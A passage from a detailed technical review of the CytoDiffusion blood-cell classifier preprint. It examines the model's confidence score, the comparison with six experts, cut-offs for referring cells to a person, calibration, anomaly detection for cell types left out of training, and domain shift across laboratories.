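This probably explains much of the improvement. A network trained on generated cells has an advantage when tested on more cells from the same generator. ResNet-50 scored higher, at 82%, after training on generated cells alone. The starting score of 27% is also suspiciously low. The network trained on real images recognised three of the most common types, so it should have scored well above that on a purely real test set. Since some classes had as few as 16 photographs, the generator may also have learned from the same real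 cells that later appeared in the tests.

Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*. They used a diffusion model to replace lesions with healthy tissue, added 1,410 of the resulting images to the training data of four classifiers, and tested the classifiers on the original 4,000 test images. With specificity fixed at 80%, sensitivity rose by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. Blood cell classifiers might gain more, since the task was different and the generated images were a small addition, but a jump of 51 points is unlikely.

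Deltadahl and colleagues do not report training other classifiers on the cell images CytoDiffusion generates. The WBCBench data would suit such an experiment because Tian and colleagues released them publicly, already split by patient. Researchers could generate extra images of promyelocytes and blasts from the training patients' cells, add them to a classifier's training data, and measure any gain in accuracy only on real cells from other patients.

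## Measuring confidence and choosing which cells a person checks

CytoDiffusion's developers want it to handle routine cells and pass difficult ones to a person. The system gets about one label in seven wrong on CytoData, so this plan works only if most of the errors fall among the cells it marks as uncertain. Deltadahl and colleagues calculate a confidence score for each cell and conclude that it measures difficulty better than human experts do.

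### The confidence score

The score is the gap between the two smallest class errors, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If a cell's average noise error is 0.24 as a neutrophil, 0.28 as an eosinophil and higher for every other type, the gap is 0.04. The preprint does not give the exact formula for rescaling, but one simple way is to divide by the largest gap in the test set. If that were 0.10, the cell's score would be 0.4.

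A score of 0.4 means only that the gap between the best label and the second-best was smaller than for cells with higher scores, not that the label has a 40% chance of being right.

The software stops early on easy cells, so it measures large gaps less precisely than small ones. This suits the purpose fairly well, because a rough estimate of a large gap will seldom make an easy cell look doubtful.

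### Ambiguous images and ignorant models

A classifier can be uncertain because the image is ambiguous or because the model has not learned enough. Statisticians call the first kind aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. If granules hide most of a nucleus, more training will not reveal its shape, and the person checking the cell needs a better photograph or another test. But if a model confuses basophils with other cells because it was trained on only 60 of them, more examples should help.

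The confidence score does not distinguish borderline cells from unfamiliar ones. A cell with errors of 0.20 and 0.21 fits two classes well, so it is probably borderline. A cell with errors of 0.40 and 0.41 has the same gap of 0.01, but it fits both classes badly and may belong to a type the model has never seen. The team uses a separate anomaly score to find unfamiliar cells.

The gap can also be large for a cell that the model has not learned to classify reliably. One way to detect this is to train several equally good models and see where they disagree. *Predictive Multiplicity in Cell-Fate Assignment* (2026) did something similar for software that predicts which type a developing cell will become, a different task from reading blood films. Of 6,000 cells, 235 failed a test of whether all the acceptable models gave them the same label. The original model had assigned high confidence to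 its labels for 201 of them.

Deltadahl and colleagues trained four models on CytoData, but each image has only one prediction from a model not trained on it. Repeating the training from different random starting points would show whether CytoDiffusion's confident labels are stable.

### Plotting accuracy against confidence

Deltadahl and colleagues judged the confidence score using a method from the study of perception. A researcher in that field might show someone spots of light of varying brightness and plot the share of correct answers against brightness. The plot is usually an S-shaped curve called a psychometric function. The team put confidence on the horizontal axis instead of brightness.

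Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016), in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*, describe the software that the team used to fit its curves. They give the standard formula:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − λ − γ) · S(x; m, w)

- x is the confidence score and ψ(x) is the expected accuracy at that score.
- S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The team used the logistic curve, 1 / (1 + e^(−5.89(x − m)/w)).
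- m is the threshold, the score at which S reaches 0.5.
- w is the width, the distance between the scores at which S is 0.05 and 0.95. A narrow curve means that accuracy rises steeply with confidence.
- γ is the guess rate, the accuracy when there is no useful signal.
- λ is the lapse rate, the share of errors that remain when the signal is as strong as possible.

With a guess rate of 0.10, a lapse rate of 0.02, a threshold of 0.2 and a width of 0.4, expected accuracy is 54% at a score of 0.2, about 94% at 0.4 and 98% at 1. The team reports its thresholds at the point where S reaches 0.8 instead of 0.5, where accuracy in this example is about 80%.

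The first term of the preprint's formula is λ, where the standard formula has γ. With the numbers above, accuracy would range from 2% to 90% under the preprint's formula, instead of from 10% to 98%. This is probably a typo, because the preprint's text describes a curve that rises from γ, and the fitting software uses the standard form.

The team grouped the scores for all 5,000 labelled CytoData images into 25 bins and fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracy across the bins. They describe the fit as excellent, with narrow ranges for the curve's threshold and width. An ideal observer, whose only uncertainty is aleatoric (from the images themselves), should produce such a curve. Deltadahl and colleagues infer from the good fit that CytoDiffusion is close to this ideal and that most of its uncertainty is aleatoric.

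The curve shows that accuracy rises with confidence, which is what a laboratory needs most. But its S shape is weak support for the inference about the ideal observer, because a poorly trained model can produce the same shape. A model trained on blurred photographs would make more mistakes than one trained on sharp ones, but its accuracy could still rise smoothly with its confidence. Better training would remove some of those mistakes, so the images would not be their only cause.

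The guess rate also suits the confidence score poorly. The team fixed it at 1/10 because CytoData has ten classes. But a score of zero means that two classes are tied for first place, and one of them will often be correct, so accuracy at zero confidence should be nearer 50% than 10%. The fitting software can allow for this by placing the lower part of the curve at negative scores, which no image can have. The curve may still describe the data well, but its lower end is weak evidence of how the model behaves.

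Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, complain that psychophysics researchers often compare fitted curves by eye. They recommend formal tests, including one that compares the fitted curve with a model in which accuracy at each level can take any value. Deltadahl and colleagues report no such test.

### The comparison with six experts

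The claim of superhuman performance is based on the 200 CytoData images that all six experts labelled. If a confidence score measures how hard an image is, people should make more mistakes on images with low scores. To test this, the team plotted each expert's accuracy against CytoDiffusion's confidence in the image and, separately, against the experts' own confidence ratings, averaged over all six. An expert's answer counted as correct if it matched the consensus label.

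The preprint shows one expert's curves, and CytoDiffusion's confidence gave the better fit for that expert. The six experts' curves also differed more clearly in threshold and width when the team used the model's confidence. Deltadahl and colleagues conclude that the model can distinguish the experts' abilities better than the experts can, and that its uncertainty estimates are better than theirs.

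CytoDiffusion's confidence score can predict where experts will disagree with their colleagues, which is impressive. But it can't be compared fairly with the experts' own confidence because the two scales are too different. CytoDiffusion's score is continuous, so it can rank almost every image. The experts chose from only four levels, which the team converted to 1 (high), 2/3, 1/3 and 0 before averaging.

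The experts mostly chose "high", which makes their scale even coarser. Six experts form 15 pairs for each image, or 3,000 pairs in all, and both experts recorded high confidence in 2,556 of them. Each expert belongs to five of an image's pairs, so an image with any lower rating accounts for at least five of the remaining 444 pairs. At most 88 images can therefore have received a lower rating. The other 112 or more all have an average of exactly 1, so the human scale cannot rank them against each other.

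The experts are partly responsible for this, since they could have used the lower ratings more often. But a haematologist who is 99% sure of one cell and 90% sure of another might reasonably call both "high". Asking for a percentage would have captured the difference. The team could also have grouped CytoDiffusion's scores into four levels, each with the same share of images as the corresponding expert rating.

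Another problem is that experts who know the limits of their knowledge are less confident where they are more likely to be wrong, but the test uses averaged confidence instead of each expert's own. Someone with 5 years of experience may be unsure about a cell that a colleague with 34 years finds easy. The junior expert's own rating might predict a mistake that the average does not reflect. Averaging can also cancel out individual quirks, so overall it could make confidence look like either a better or a worse predictor of mistakes.

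Another limitation is that the consensus label reflects what the experts agreed on, which may not be correct. CytoDiffusion also learned from thousands of other labels from the same six people, so it may have learned which cells they tend to confuse. That would be useful in their own hospital but might not apply to other experts.

The sample is also small, with 200 images in 12 bins, or about 17 per bin on average. If an expert's true accuracy in a bin is 90%, the observed figure could be 14 percentage points off. An expert who agreed with the consensus on 90% of the images would contribute only 20 errors to the whole curve.

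A simpler comparison would use the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so the two scales could have different units, although the experts' many tied ratings would still count against them. The team could calculate it for each expert's ratings of their own answers and for CytoDiffusion's confidence in its own. Until someone does this, the evidence supports only the more modest conclusion that CytoDiffusion's score tracks which cells are difficult for these experts.

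### Is the model ever certain and wrong?

In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Simon Deltadahl said that the model "would never say it was certain and then be wrong". The announcement does not define "certain", which matters because anyone can make the claim true of a finite test by setting the confidence cut-off just above the most confident error. To test the claim properly, the team would have to set the cut-off using one set of images and count the errors above it in another.

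Even a perfect result on new images would leave some doubt about the true error rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The rule works well for more than 30 cases.

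Even with no errors in 300 confident classifications, the true error rate could therefore be about 1%. A laboratory that examined 200 cells on each of 100 films a day and automatically accepted 80% of the labels would accept 16,000 labels a day, of which 160 would be wrong at that rate. If CytoDiffusion had classified all 5,000 labelled CytoData images confidently and correctly, the upper limit on the error rate would still be 0.06%, or about ten errors a day.

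"Never wrong when certain" means that the lapse rate is zero, which the team's own analysis does not assume. Before seeing the data, the team gave the lapse rate a probability distribution with an average of about 9%. The preprint reports estimates only for the threshold and width. Schütt and colleagues warn against fixing the lapse rate at zero, because a few careless errors can then badly distort the other estimates. Prins and Kingdom add that typical perception experiments contain very little information about the lapse rate. CytoData is much larger than those experiments, so the team could probably estimate the rate reasonably well and publish it.

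Wrong reference labels make the claim harder to test, because a correct answer can look like a confident mistake, and a mistake that both the model and the expert made can go unnoticed.

CytoDiffusion can also be confident in a wrong label. It can occasionally eliminate the correct class early. A stain that makes one cell type resemble another could also produce a large gap in favour of the wrong label, and running more rounds would not correct the error.

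### Setting a cut-off for referral

A system can be useful even if some of its confident labels are wrong. Selective prediction means accepting the labels above a chosen confidence score and referring the rest to a person. Physics World describes this as a possible use of CytoDiffusion, and The Pathologist argues that software of this kind helps laboratories most by sorting cells this way.

In a hypothetical example, a program classifies 1,000 cells and gets 106 wrong, so its accuracy is 89.4%. The laboratory accepts the 800 most confident labels, which include 16 errors, and a person checks the other 200, which include 90. The accepted labels are 98% accurate, and the person sees 85% of the errors by checking a fifth of the cells. A random fifth would contain about 21 errors.

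If the reader labels every referred cell correctly, 16 errors remain. That assumption is optimistic because these are the hardest cells. A reader who gets 90% of them right adds 20 errors, for a total of 36 and an overall accuracy of 96.4%. The reader would also have to reject almost half of the program's suggestions, which might be tiring or encourage a healthy suspicion of them.

Muminov and Pham report real results of this kind for CytoDINO, their classifier of bone marrow cells. The last two columns convert their percentages into numbers per 1,000 cells.

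| Share of labels accepted | Accuracy of accepted labels | Cells referred | Errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.3% | 98.2% | 67 | 17 |
| 78.5% | 99.2% | 215 | 6 |
| 66.7% | 99.5% | 333 | 3 |

Moving from the first row to the second adds 148 referrals and removes about 11 errors. Moving to the third row adds another 118 referrals but removes only about 3 more errors. Some confident errors remain even when a person checks a third of the cells. Deltadahl and colleagues do not publish a table like this for CytoDiffusion, although they have the data to make one.

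The right cut-off depends on which errors remain, since sixteen blasts labelled as lymphocytes matter far more than sixteen mature neutrophils labelled as bands. A laboratory could set a stricter cut-off for some cell types, or send a person every cell for which "blast" is a close second. CytoDiffusion suits this approach because it calculates an error for each possible cell type.

Other systems use confidence without a single cut-off. *On-Device Multi-Species Malaria Detection with Uncertainty-Calibrated Slide-Level Aggregation* (2026) ranks a patient's images so that a clinician can start with the most uncertain. The ranking also depends on unusual parasite counts and signs of more than one malaria species. The system adds up confidence scores instead of counting each detection as one, so two doubtful parasites with scores of 0.5 add as much to the total as one certain parasite. These sums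 were too low on the validation images, so the researchers multiply the parasite total by 1.306. A blood film program could estimate the percentage of blasts in a similar way.

The same kind of score can be useful for whole patients. cAltomorph, the model in *Transformer-Based Hematological Malignancy Prediction from Peripheral Blood Smears in a Real-World Cohort* (2025), predicts blood diseases from a patient's cell images. When its leading diagnoses have close scores, the disease is often one that is hard to recognise from blood alone.

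### Turning scores into probabilities

Sorting cells by difficulty requires only a good ranking, but a laboratory needs calibrated probabilities if it wants to keep the error rate below 1% or show how likely a label is to be right. A program is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often its labels are correct. For example, about 90% of the labels it gives a probability of 90% should be correct.

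The expected calibration error is a common measure of miscalibration. It is the average gap between the probability a program gives its labels and the share of those labels that are correct. If a program gives 100 labels a probability of 90% and 80 are correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. If it gives another 100 labels a probability of 60% and 60 are correct, the gap is zero. The expected calibration error for all 200 labels is 5 percentage points.

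A program can be perfectly calibrated and still not help in choosing which cells to refer to a person. For example, a program that is right 86% of the time could report 86% confidence for every cell. A score can also rank cells perfectly even if its values don't work as probabilities.

CytoDiffusion's score is in arbitrary units, but a laboratory could use the psychometric curve to convert it into a probability that the label is correct. It would fit the curve to one set of labelled cells, read off the expected accuracy for each score, and check the result on another set. It could then weigh the harm of a wrong label against the effort of checking a cell. If accepting a wrong label is 50 times as bad as having to check a cell, the laboratory should refer to a person any cell whose label has more than a 2% chance of being wrong.

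### When the images or patients change

A cut-off that works in one laboratory may fail in another. A new stain might reduce the gap between classes for nearly every cell, so that the software refers far too many cells to a person. That would waste time but would be noticeable. It would be more dangerous if accuracy fell while the scores stayed high, because the software would accept more errors without any obvious warning.

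Deltadahl and colleagues analysed confidence only on CytoData, whose images all come from one hospital. They measured accuracy on images from other microscopes and stains, but did not check whether confidence fell when accuracy did. They could check this with the predictions they already have.

If the software rescales scores by dividing each gap by the largest in each new batch, one exceptionally easy cell could change the score of every other cell in that batch. A gap of 0.03 becomes 0.6 when the largest gap is 0.05, but 0.3 when the largest is 0.10. A laboratory should therefore keep the scale fixed after choosing its cut-off.

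A change in patients can raise the error rate even if the microscope and stain stay the same. For example, at a given cut-off, 1% of accepted normal cells and 10% of accepted blasts might be mislabelled. The overall error rate would be about 1.5% if blasts made up 5% of the accepted cells, and 5.5% if they made up half. A cut-off chosen on mostly healthy blood could therefore perform much worse on films from patients with leukaemia, where mistakes matter most.

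A laboratory would need to label some of its own accepted cells, including abnormal ones, before relying on a cut-off. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 accepted blasts with no errors to show that the error rate for blasts was below 1%. A small hospital might take a long time to collect that many.

### How people respond to an AI's stated confidence

When a program refers a cell to a person, the laboratory must decide whether to show that person the program's confidence. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues tested how seeing an AI's confidence affects people's later judgements (*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, November 2026). They recruited 300 novices online and asked them to estimate the probability that white blood cells were blasts. Three specialists had agreed on the correct label for every image.

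The participants first studied 40 examples. They then judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each one. For the next 100 cells, they saw an AI's prediction after each judgement instead. In the final test, they saw neither the correct answers nor the AI's predictions. Half of the cells in each stage were blasts.

All participants saw predictions from the same AI, which was about 94% accurate, but each group of 100 saw them in a different form. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four fifths of the cells. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

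The table compares the first stage with the final test. Calibration error is the average squared difference between the participants' probabilities and the actual frequencies, so lower is better.

| Form of AI prediction | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063 → 0.041 | 70.3% → 73.9% |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 → 0.068 | 69.2% → 72.2% |
| Labels only | 0.067 → 0.067 | 67.3% → 69.9% |

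Only the cautious probabilities improved participants' calibration. Expected calibration error fell from about 21 to 16 percentage points in the group that saw them and barely changed in the other two groups. Accuracy rose by a similar amount in all three groups.

Most participants were far too confident at first. In the group that saw cautious probabilities, average fitted values show that cells participants rated 90% likely to be blasts were blasts about 68% of the time at first and about 76% in the final test. The group became more cautious overall but showed no sign of having learned which cells deserved more doubt. The recalibrated AI's probabilities matched its actual accuracy more closely, but its near-certain predictions did not correct the novices' overconfidence.

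These findings apply most directly to training, because the participants were not haematologists, completed everything in one session, and took the final test without the AI. The findings do not justify understating CytoDiffusion's confidence to experienced laboratory staff. Hegeman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people using an AI made more accurate decisions when it expressed more certainty, because they trusted it more. They recommend keeping the model's calibrated probability available and telling users when the displayed confidence has been lowered for teaching.

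## Flagging cell types absent from the training images

CytoDiffusion has to give every cell one of the labels it learned in training, even when none is right. Deltadahl and colleagues therefore calculate a separate anomaly score, which is low for cells that look unfamiliar. To test it, they left one cell type out of the training images and checked whether cells of that type scored lower than familiar cells.

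### Leaving out blasts and erythroblasts

In the first experiment, the team removed all 5,036 blasts from the Bodzas collection. It also merged band and mature neutrophils, so the model learned six types: neutrophils, eosinophils, basophils, lymphocytes, monocytes and erythroblasts. In the second, the team removed 1,513 erythroblasts from PBC, which left seven types. (Acevedo and colleagues list 1,551 erythroblasts, and the preprint does not explain the difference.)

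The team trained each model for 140,000 steps on 70% of the remaining images and kept 10% for validation. The other 20% went into the test set with all the withheld cells. The first test set had about 2,200 familiar cells and 5,036 blasts, and the second had about 3,100 familiar cells and 1,513 erythroblasts. The team compared CytoDiffusion only with ViT-B/16, the vision transformer from the accuracy tests.

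| Withheld type | CytoDiffusion, AUC | ViT-B/16, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Blasts (preprint) | 0.982 | 0.698 |
| Erythroblasts (preprint) | 0.990 | 0.918 |
| Erythroblasts (published) | 0.990 | 0.916 |

CytoDiffusion gives a random blast a lower score than a random cell of a type in its training images about 98% of the time, compared with about 70% for the transformer. The transformer may do worse because its discriminative training never required it to learn how blasts differ from lymphocytes.

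In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness with everyday photographs. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to use its internal features to flag dogs as a class absent from training. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network's features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily.

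Flagging unfamiliar cell types would probably be harder for CytoDiffusion in a working laboratory than in these tests. The training and test images may include cells from the same patients, so a normal neutrophil from a new patient could differ more from the training images than the test cells did and be wrongly flagged. Neither dataset has a class for artefacts or burst cells, which appear on real blood films and might also be flagged.

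The blasts all come from people with leukaemia, so a model could partly be detecting differences between films rather than between cells. Bodzas and colleagues reduced this risk by using one microscope throughout and by including mature cells from diseased patients in the normal classes. Comparing blasts only with mature cells from the same films would largely remove the risk.

### Sensitivity and the choice of threshold

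Freeman reports that CytoDiffusion had a sensitivity of 0.905 and a specificity of 0.962 in the published version of the blast experiment. At those rates, it would flag about 4,560 of the blasts in the preprint's test set, miss about 480, and wrongly flag about 80 of the 2,200 familiar cells. The discriminative model's sensitivity was only 0.281.

Sensitivity, unlike the AUC, changes with the threshold. Freeman gives no specificity for the discriminative model, so its sensitivity of 0.281 could partly reflect a strict threshold.

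A rough comparison of the two models at equal specificity or sensitivity can assume that the scores of blasts and of familiar cells follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.698, the transformer would then catch only about 15% of blasts at CytoDiffusion's specificity. To match CytoDiffusion's sensitivity, it would have to wrongly flag about 72% of familiar cells. CytoDiffusion's advantage in this test is therefore large at any sensible threshold.

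Freeman does not say how the team chose the threshold. A laboratory cannot set it using a cell type it has never seen, but it can set it using familiar cells alone, for instance by flagging any cell that scores lower than 96% of them. If the team instead chose the threshold that worked best on the test blasts, 0.905 is somewhat optimistic.

### How the anomaly score works

The team adapted the score from methods for finding brain lesions and network attacks. The software calculates it from the noise errors for all the known classes:

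1. It divides each error by the mean of all the errors for that image.
2. It finds the average difference between the smallest error and each of the others.
3. It subtracts the average difference between the other errors, taken in pairs.

In symbols, with r₁ for the smallest rescaled error and j and k for any two of the other classes:

A = mean of (rⱼ − r₁) − mean of |rⱼ − rₖ|

Here is the calculation for two invented cells in a model with four classes. Each cell's errors already average 1, so the first step leaves them unchanged.

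| | Familiar cell | Unfamiliar cell |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.80, 1.05, 1.07, 1.08 | 0.97, 0.99, 1.01, 1.03 |
| Differences from the smallest | 0.25, 0.27, 0.28 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 |
| Average | 0.267 | 0.040 |
| Differences between the others | 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.04, 0.02 |
| Average | 0.020 | 0.027 |
| Anomaly score | 0.247 | 0.013 |

The first cell fits one class much better than the rest, which are all about equally poor fits. The second cell fits no class much better than any other, so its score is close to zero.

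### Strange cells that resemble one known type

The score measures whether one class stands out from the others, not how well the cell fits that class. If all four errors for the familiar cell doubled, to 1.60, 2.10, 2.14 and 2.16, its score would still be 0.247, because the first step divides the errors by their mean, which would also double. A blast could therefore pass as familiar if it fit the lymphocyte class poorly but fit every other class much worse.

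This weakens one of the main arguments for generative classifiers, that they can recognise an unfamiliar cell because no class accounts for it well. CytoDiffusion has the information to check whether any class does, but its anomaly score discards that information.

The score can also be low for an ordinary cell that falls between two known types. Errors of 0.90, 0.91, 1.09 and 1.10 give a score of about 0.007, lower than the unfamiliar cell's score in the table. The problem is milder with more classes. With six or seven, as in the team's experiments, a cell that fits two types equally well scores roughly 40% to 50% of what it would with one clear match.

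Li, Lu and colleagues make a broader version of this objection, arguing that doubt about which label is right is different from doubt about whether any label is right. They mainly criticise discriminative models, but the point also applies to CytoDiffusion's score, which only compares known labels with one another. For a laboratory, passing a strange cell as a clear match is more dangerous than flagging a borderline cell, which does little harm because a person should probably look at it anyway.

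The high AUCs show that few of the withheld blasts and erythroblasts passed as clear matches for types in the training images, but other withheld types might do so more often. For example, if the team trained the model on mature neutrophils but not band neutrophils, most bands would probably pass as mature ones. The University of Cambridge says that CytoDiffusion can spot unusual or rare cells in general, but the preprint tests only two types. Withholding each of the other types in turn would show which ones it can flag.

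### Why a good fit can also mislead

CytoDiffusion could also flag any cell whose smallest error is unusually large, meaning that the cell fits even its best class badly, but research on generative models shows that this check can fail too.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave them photographs of house numbers. The models assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than the kind of picture they had trained on. This happened with three different families of generative model. One model needed an average of 3.46 bits per colour value to encode new photographs of animals and vehicles but only 2.39 for house numbers, and fewer bits means a higher likelihood.

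In this classic case, a likelihood-based detector can have an AUC below 0.10, according to *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026). This is far worse than guessing because the detector usually scores unfamiliar images as more familiar than familiar ones.

One cause is that simple images are easier to predict. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that the simplest images always had the highest likelihoods. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites another explanation, that models rely on backgrounds and other low-level features that unfamiliar images can share. On a blood film, an unfamiliar cell is surrounded by the same red cells and stained background as a normal one.

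Diffusion models have similar problems. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, point out that a diffusion model may restore unfamiliar images from noise at least as well as familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), likelihoods from a diffusion model correctly ranked eight of nine unfamiliar sets of molecules but wrongly marked the ninth, which contained simple interactions, as familiar.

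This research did not test CytoDiffusion, whose anomaly score is not a likelihood, but it suggests why dividing by the mean might be useful. A smooth blast could give smaller noise errors than a grainy eosinophil under every label because it has less detail to predict. If the smoothness lowers all the errors in proportion, the division cancels the effect. However, the division also prevents the score from showing when a cell fits every class badly.

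Combining several signals may work better. Javid and colleagues added a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are, which raised the average AUC by about 6 percentage points over the strongest rival methods. When the molecule study added information about the path between the data and pure noise, its method detected the set it had missed. CytoDiffusion could combine its score with the smallest error, compared with the usual errors for that cell type. Deltadahl and colleagues do not report trying this.

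### Was the vision transformer a fair rival?

ViT-B/16 was the weaker of the team's two discriminative models in the accuracy tests. The preprint gives no anomaly results for the stronger one, EfficientNetV2-M.

The team also scored the transformer in an unusual way, by applying CytoDiffusion's formula to the transformer's logits, the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The formula divides values by their mean. CytoDiffusion's noise errors are always positive, but logits can be negative, so the division can produce nonsense. For example, logits of 6, −1, −2 and −2 have a mean of 0.25, so the division multiplies each by 4. If the last logit is −3.4 instead, the mean is −0.1 and the division multiplies each by −10, which turns the largest into the smallest.

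The preprint does not make clear whether the team kept this step for the transformer. If they did, the formula may partly explain the transformer's poor result on blasts. The formula cannot have failed completely, since the transformer reached an AUC of 0.918 on erythroblasts.

Standard scores for discriminative networks would make a fairer comparison. The simplest is the network's highest class probability, which Li, Lu and colleagues describe as still highly competitive. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's features for an image are from the centre of the nearest known class, allowing for how much those features normally vary.

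*Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) used this distance in a similar experiment on liver tissue. The researchers left dying cells out of training, and the system still detected them. It also flagged several unlabelled areas, and a pathologist confirmed that they contained dying cells. Experts could likewise review the familiar cells that CytoDiffusion flagged to see whether some of the apparent false alarms were labelling mistakes.

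### Dedicated anomaly detectors

The preprint also doesn't compare CytoDiffusion with software designed to find anomalies. Such detectors usually learn from normal cells alone, without labels for the different types. Chatterjee, Sivakumar and Mukhopadhyay tested several on blood cells in *Group Equivariant Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Computational Cytology* (2026). Their own detector adds noise to an image of a cell, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and measures how much the result differs from the original. A model trained only on mature cells should restore an immature cell less accurately.

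They trained the detectors on 10,383 mature white cells from the Munich collection that the CytoDiff team also used. The test set had 4,450 mature cells and 3,532 immature or other cells. In a second test, on bone marrow, typical lymphocytes counted as normal, and blasts and other rare cells counted as abnormal.

| Detector | Blood films, AUC | Bone marrow, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The team's diffusion model (best version for each test) | 0.720 | 0.684 |
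| BerDiff (diffusion) | 0.709 | 0.551 |
| AnoDDPM (diffusion) | 0.694 | 0.633 |
| f-AnoGAN (generative adversarial network) | 0.539 | 0.595 |
| Deep SVDD (distance from a centre) | 0.515 | 0.613 |

The team's main change was to make the score depend less on how a cell is rotated or flipped. On blood films, the method's lead over BerDiff was not statistically significant. Of the 400 cells that the team's best model ranked as most abnormal, 325 were immature or other cells, compared with about 177 expected in a random 400. CytoDiffusion already rotates and flips each image at random while classifying it, which probably makes its score less sensitive to orientation too.

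CytoDiffusion's AUC of 0.982 for blasts is far higher than any of these, but it was measured on different images and different abnormal cells. CytoDiffusion also had a label for every training cell, whereas the dedicated detectors had to treat all mature cells as one varied group. Testing both kinds of system on the Bodzas images would show how much of the gap comes from the labels and how much from the data.

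The results of dedicated detectors also vary widely between studies. In the table, Deep SVDD did little better than guessing on blood films. It trains a network to place normal cells close to a central point and scores a new cell by its distance from that point. In *Needle in a Haystack*, Chatterjee, Basic and colleagues (2026) adapted it for bone marrow and oral cancer images. It was the best of their methods at ranking abnormal cells when these made up 1% or less of the total, and it sometimes beat a classifier trained on labelled abnormal cells.

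Other detectors have done badly when blasts are rare. *Comparison of anomaly detection and supervised learning for acute myeloid leukemia* (2026) tested four of them on flow cytometry measurements instead of images. The best reached an F1 of 0.718 in cross-validation, but none exceeded 0.194 on a follow-up sample with about 1% blasts. Part of that drop is expected because false alarms more easily outnumber correct flags when blasts are rare. In CytoDiffusion's test, about 70% of the cells were blasts.

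### What a sensitivity of 0.905 means

0.905 is the share of individual blasts that CytoDiffusion flagged after the team deliberately kept blasts out of its training. The share of people with leukaemia whom the system would identify is a different figure, because it also depends on how many cells the system examines and how many flags it takes to raise an alarm.

A laboratory that wanted to find blasts would include them in training, so the blasts withheld from training in CytoDiffusion's test are best thought of as stand-ins for cells that nobody had thought to include. Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, included blasts when they trained on the Bodzas collection. Their combination of three small networks classified about 99% of 3,205 test images correctly across all nine cell types. They say that the 16 patients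 in the test set supplied no training images, although Bodzas and colleagues do not mention patient codes in their description of the public files.

The experiment also cannot support the title of the University of Cambridge's press release, which says the tool spots abnormalities "missed by doctors". A trained person had already labelled every blast in the test, and the preprint compares the system's anomaly detection only with that of another neural network.

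The preprint gives no results by patient or by type of blast, so the overall rate also doesn't show which blasts the system missed. The 5,036 blasts came from 33 patients, an average of about 150 each. The 480 or so missed blasts could be spread evenly among the patients, or they could include nearly every blast from three of them. They could also be mostly lymphoid blasts, which might be mistaken for lymphocytes more easily than myeloid blasts are.

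## Using the model in another laboratory

A classifier that works well in one hospital can fail in another, because a different stain, microscope or camera changes how the same cell looks. Researchers call this domain shift. CytoDiffusion performed better than competing models when Deltadahl and colleagues tested them on images from other equipment. But those tests included only normal cell types, and research from 2026 shows that blood cell classifiers can perform badly on images from a new source.

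### How equipment changes the picture

*Robust White Blood Cell Classification with Stain-Normalized Decoupled Learning and Ensembling* (2026) lists colour, contrast and resolution among the differences between image sources. A more alkaline stain makes cells look bluer and a more acidic one makes them redder, so eosinophil granules can be vivid orange in one laboratory and dull in another. The microscope's lamp and lenses affect brightness and sharpness. The camera's software adjusts the colours and smooths noise, which can blur fine granules.

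A classifier trained on one laboratory's images can misjudge cell size in images taken at a different magnification. If each pixel in the first laboratory's images covers 0.1 micrometres, a lymphocyte 10 micrometres across is 100 pixels wide. If each pixel in the second laboratory's images covers 0.07 micrometres, the same cell is 143 pixels wide, as large as a small monocyte in the first laboratory's images.

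Sharma and Tapadiva measured how much neural networks pick up about where an image came from. They ran 11 existing networks on four collections of blood cell images, using equal numbers of each cell type from every collection. Simple classifiers working from the networks' internal features identified the collection 99.7% of the time on average (guessing would give 25%), but the cell type only 89.1% of the time (guessing would give 20%).

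They then removed the parts of the features that best separated the collections. After that, classifiers trained on one collection scored 0.063 higher in macro-F1 on the others and no lower on their own collection, so the classifiers had been relying partly on signs of the equipment.

Some network designs make the problem much worse. In *Benchmarking White Blood Cell Classification Under Domain Shift*, Tsutsui, Su and Wen (2023) trained ResNet-50 on Raabin-WBC. It scored 98.53% on the main test set, which came from the same equipment as the training images, but only 23.11% on LISC, which has a different stain, microscope and camera. Guessing would score 20%. The cause was batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values using averages from the training images. Those averages no longer fit when the stain changes. Replacing batch normalisation with a step that calculates averages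 from each image separately raised accuracy on LISC to 73.07% and barely changed accuracy on the main test set.

### The tests on Test-B and LISC

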